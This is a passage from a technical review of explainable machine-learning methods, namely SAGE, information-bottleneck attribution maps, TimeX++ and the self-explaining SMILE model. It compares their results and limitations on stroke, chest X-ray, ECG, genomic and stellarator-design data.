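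*Predicting post-stroke functional outcome using explainable machine learning and integrated data* (2026) uses SAGE to compare a neural network with two simpler models, logistic regression and boosted trees, trained on patient records. It computes SAGE values on held-out patients, averages them over repeated splits of the data and rescales them into shares of each model's performance. The shares make the models easy to compare, but they don't show how well each model performs, so a feature could have a 30% share in both a good model and a poor one. The study also selects features before training and gives a feature a score of zero in any split where the selection step rejects it. An informative feature can therefore score zero because the selection step kept another feature with the same information.

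*Secondary Prevention of AFAIS* (2025) describes a planned study of repeat strokes within 90 days that will use regression, machine learning and deep learning. For each model, the study will use SHAP to explain 20 individual predictions, half of them borderline or wrong, and SAGE to score the features over the whole test set. SAGE is attractive partly because it readily provides standard errors. The SAGE scores will measure each feature's contribution to AUC, which compares pairs of patients instead of averaging a loss over single patients, so they will not be in bits or be averages of LossSHAP values.

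The best independent check on a SAGE result comes from fusion research, although the model is not a neural network. A stellarator confines hot plasma with a twisted magnetic field. Rodríguez and Plunk (2026), in *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database*, generated more than 800,000 stellarator designs, most of them from eight input parameters, and asked which parameters determine how far the magnet coils can be from the plasma. Conditional SAGE and a permutation test both gave high scores to a parameter that controls how the plasma's central axis twists out of a plane. The equations for the magnetic field explain these scores. In these designs the axis has to be straight where the field is weakest, so the twist there limits the distance to the coils.

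The agreement between the two scoring methods is weaker evidence than the theory. Rodríguez and Plunk chose the inputs on a regular grid, so the features are largely independent, apart from combinations that gave no valid design. Conditional sampling makes little difference when features are largely independent.

### Bottlenecks on finished networks

IBA highlights just enough evidence for a prediction, which is a drawback in radiology because the map may leave out a second lesion. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, developed a variant called Inverse IBA for chest X-ray networks built on the DenseNet-121 design. Inverse IBA removes as little as possible while destroying the prediction. The next layer receives

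Z = λε + (1 − λ)R,

so a mask value λ of 1 now replaces an activation R with noise ε. If either of two lesions is enough for the diagnosis, the mask has to cover both. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, IBA highlighted two regions with the highest severity score, while Inverse IBA highlighted all such regions and a milder one.

Inverse IBA finds every region with predictive information only when the evidence is redundant, although Khakzar and colleagues state the claim without this condition. In the three-bit example, replacing either X1 or X2 with noise ruins the output of a model that computes X1 XOR X2, so Inverse IBA would highlight only one of them. IBA does the opposite and keeps both features in a synergistic pair but only one of two copies. Someone who needs to see all the evidence should therefore compute both maps.

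A third variant, Multi-layer IBA, keeps only the areas that IBA highlights at each of three depths, which gives sharper maps. Khakzar and colleagues compared the maps with boxes experts had drawn around signs of eight diseases, and with the lung regions that had the highest COVID-19 severity score. The table gives the area where map and reference overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

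| Method | Eight chest diseases | Most severe COVID-19 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Plain gradients | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.257 |

Multi-layer IBA did best, but even its overlap is low, either because the maps are poor or because the network uses areas outside the boxes. One comparison suggests that the network is at least partly responsible. Khakzar and colleagues trained a second network that gave more weight to positive cases. Its AUC was almost the same as the ordinary network's (0.788 against 0.790), but its Inverse IBA maps overlapped more with the boxes (0.065 against 0.024). Since the explanation method was the same, the two networks probably used different parts of the image, which could not be seen from their AUCs alone.

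They also adapted IBA to a network that predicts the total severity of COVID-19, a number from 0 to 18 obtained by adding the scores of six lung regions. The network was not trained on the regional scores, yet the IBA maps had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.48 with them, compared with almost zero for random maps. This is encouraging, but random maps are an easy baseline. If pixels outside the lungs counted as zero, even a map that covered both lungs evenly could have a positive correlation.

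Recordings such as electrocardiograms present another difficulty, because blanking out part of one can produce a signal that no heart would make. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* addresses this with TimeX++, which explains a finished classifier, usually a transformer. One network chooses which time points to keep, and another turns the result into a realistic recording for the classifier to judge. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, the information penalty for a time point is

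π log₂(π/r) + (1 − π) log₂((1 − π)/(1 − r))

in bits, where π is the probability of keeping the point and r is a target set in advance. For attribution r is 0.5, so the penalty is one bit for a point that the mask certainly keeps and also one bit for a point that it certainly drops. This does nothing to favour a small explanation. For counterfactuals r is 0.1, and keeping a point adds 3.3 bits while dropping it adds only 0.15. In both cases the bits describe the mask and not the recording, so a flat stretch has the same penalty as a heartbeat.

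On four synthetic datasets, TimeX++ was better than six other methods at finding the relevant time points, scoring 0.76 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On electrocardiograms it scored 0.66, and the next best method scored 0.47. But the advantage depends on the classifier. For a convolutional network on one synthetic dataset, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 and TimeX++ scored 0.91. The classifier may also have learned to use something other than the time points the researchers designed to be relevant.

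For real recordings without known answers, the researchers removed the 10% of points with the highest scores. On epilepsy data, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.845 when they replaced those points with averages and to 0.355 when they used zeros. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rank cases in the wrong order, so the zeros pushed it toward wrong predictions as well as removing information.

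TimeX++ may also leak information. The network that produces the realistic recording receives the whole original recording as well as the mask, so it could pass on evidence from points that the mask was meant to remove. A penalty discourages this by keeping the new recording close to a version with random background values in the gaps, but it does not rule leakage out. IBA's conclusion about regions with a score of zero therefore does not apply to TimeX++.

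On electrocardiograms, the counterfactual version of TimeX++ changed about 8% of the recording, at points the mask had selected, and obtained the intended prediction 85% of the time. Two older methods always succeeded but altered 70% and 100% of the recording. TimeX++ made larger changes than they did at the points it altered. These results confirm that changing the selected points can alter the classifier's output, but they do not show that those points have any causal role in the patient's condition.

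### Models trained to explain themselves

Instead of explaining a finished network, one can train a model that selects features and predicts from the selection. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, do this for diagnoses that combine several kinds of medical data. The model works in three steps:

1. For each kind of data, a selector network scores every element, such as an image patch, a gene or a blood test, and keeps the k highest.
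2. A separate encoder for each kind of data turns the selected elements into a short list of numbers.
3. A classifier combines the lists and makes the diagnosis.

All the parts train together. The objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises the information that the selected elements retain about the input. Without this penalty, it reduces to INVASE's objective.

In one test, SMILE used 30 of 100 patches from a lung scan and 20 of 81 clinical measurements to predict which COVID-19 patients would have severe symptoms. Its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model. So selecting features did not require giving up accuracy, at least on this dataset.

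A self-explaining model can support a stronger claim than a post-hoc map. The original network may still have used a region with an IBA score of zero. But if a self-explaining model hides a region completely, its classifier cannot have used the region's values directly, because it never receives them. This claim applies only to the new model, so it doesn't help a hospital understand a network it already uses.

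Even this claim isn't fully supported, because the selector's choice of features can reveal the label, as with L2X and INVASE. There are enough ways to choose 30 patches out of 100 that the choice alone could convey up to 85 bits, while a prediction of severe or mild symptoms needs only one bit.

SMILE's information penalty doesn't necessarily prevent label leakage and can in principle make it worse. In the three-bit example, a selector that doesn't encode the label in its choice of features shows X1 and X2, which retain two bits about the input. The earlier code, which shows X1 only when the label is 1, reveals the label equally well but retains 1.5 bits, so the penalty would favour it.

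Yang and colleagues also tried random masks, which lowered accuracy on the COVID-19 data to 80.3%. So the learned selection helps, but it would help whether the selector found good evidence or encoded the answer. The tests that Jethani and colleagues and Puli and colleagues developed for label leakage would be more informative.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues compared SMILE with LIME and SHAP explanations of a similar model that has no selector. They kept only the highlighted image regions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On the COVID-19 scans, the average fall was 30% for SMILE, 36% for LIME and 48% for SHAP. The comparison favours SMILE because only its classifier learned from masked images. SMILE's 30% fall is also surprising, because the model should already be predicting from the selected patches alone. Perhaps the selector chooses different patches when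 it receives the masked scan, or the mask is soft enough to let some of the other patches through. Either would weaken the claim that the hidden patches have no influence.

Yang and colleagues checked the features that SMILE selected by looking for earlier research linking them to the disease. This is weak confirmation for genes, because researchers have linked a great many genes to cancer. The study they cite for one breast cancer gene, TEX10, is about colorectal cancer. Earlier research was also weak confirmation in the SAGE experiments, where the breast cancer genes were partly hand-picked.

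Yang and colleagues are more cautious about depression. In six of ten training runs, SMILE highlighted an area towards the back of the brain, where an analysis of 64 groups of participants had found thinner cortex in people with depression. However, that analysis included the consortium that supplied SMILE's data. The maps for patients and healthy people also overlapped substantially, so the researchers do not treat them as markers of depression.

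Training can also change a classifier without making it produce its own explanations. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) describes the training method that led to the worse deletion scores on pet photographs in the last section. At each step, the method finds the pixels to which the network's confidence is most sensitive, builds a soft mask around them and penalises variation in sensitivity outside the mask.

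Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points in all 20 combinations of dataset and network. On photographs of birds, pets and dogs, the average insertion scores of ordinary attribution maps improved in all 12 combinations, but deletion scores got worse in nine. In one test, a random mask produced 3.2 points of the 10.7-point gain in insertion, so some of the benefit does not depend on finding the right region. Training took about 2.4 times as long.

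Unlike SMILE, this classifier still receives the whole image, and its maps need the same checks as any other post-hoc explanation. Shu states that the method does not estimate the quantities in the original information bottleneck. Its results therefore concern clearer maps and better accuracy, not how many bits the network uses.

### Which method suits which data

Most of these studies fit a simple rule, which is to use SAGE for tables with a modest number of columns and bottleneck methods for single images and signals. The stroke-recurrence plan and the stellarator study each have eight features, while IBA and TimeX++ explain individual X-rays and recordings.

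Grouping lets SAGE handle much larger inputs. In the Wi-Fi study, one input combines seven antenna signals, 994 frequencies and 50 moments in time, or 347,900 numbers. With each number as a player and 200 fillings per step, one round of the sampling algorithm would take about 70 million predictions. With each antenna signal as a player, it takes 1,400. Guarino and colleagues also grouped the same numbers by time and by frequency. But each grouping gives scores only for its own groups, so an antenna's score doesn't show which of its frequencies matter.

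The speed of the model limits the use of SAGE, as does the number of features. Rodríguez and Plunk found conditional SAGE so slow, even with eight features, that they used a fast ensemble of decision trees for it. A large neural network would be slower still, so marginal SAGE may be the practical choice for deep models, though it lacks conditional SAGE's link to mutual information.

A global score is useful only if the feature also means the same thing in every example. The fourth input from an antenna array always comes from the same antenna, and a brain region can correspond across patients once software has aligned the scans. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* (2025) uses SAGE this way to relate structural features from brain scans to age and cognition. In photographs, however, the top left corner may show sky in one picture and a dog in the next, so its average score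 reveals little about either. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the computation but doesn't solve this problem.

The rule also fails in the other direction, since SMILE applies a bottleneck to tables of genes and clinical measurements. This is reasonable when a doctor wants an explanation for one patient. The kind of question is therefore a better guide to choosing a method than the kind of data, because SAGE measures what helps a model across a population, while a bottleneck shows what is enough for one prediction.

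Counting how often a bottleneck selects each feature does not turn its local explanations into SAGE scores. In SMILE's depression maps, for example, the model selected many of the same brain areas in patients and healthy people, so selection frequency does not measure how much each area helped to distinguish the two groups.
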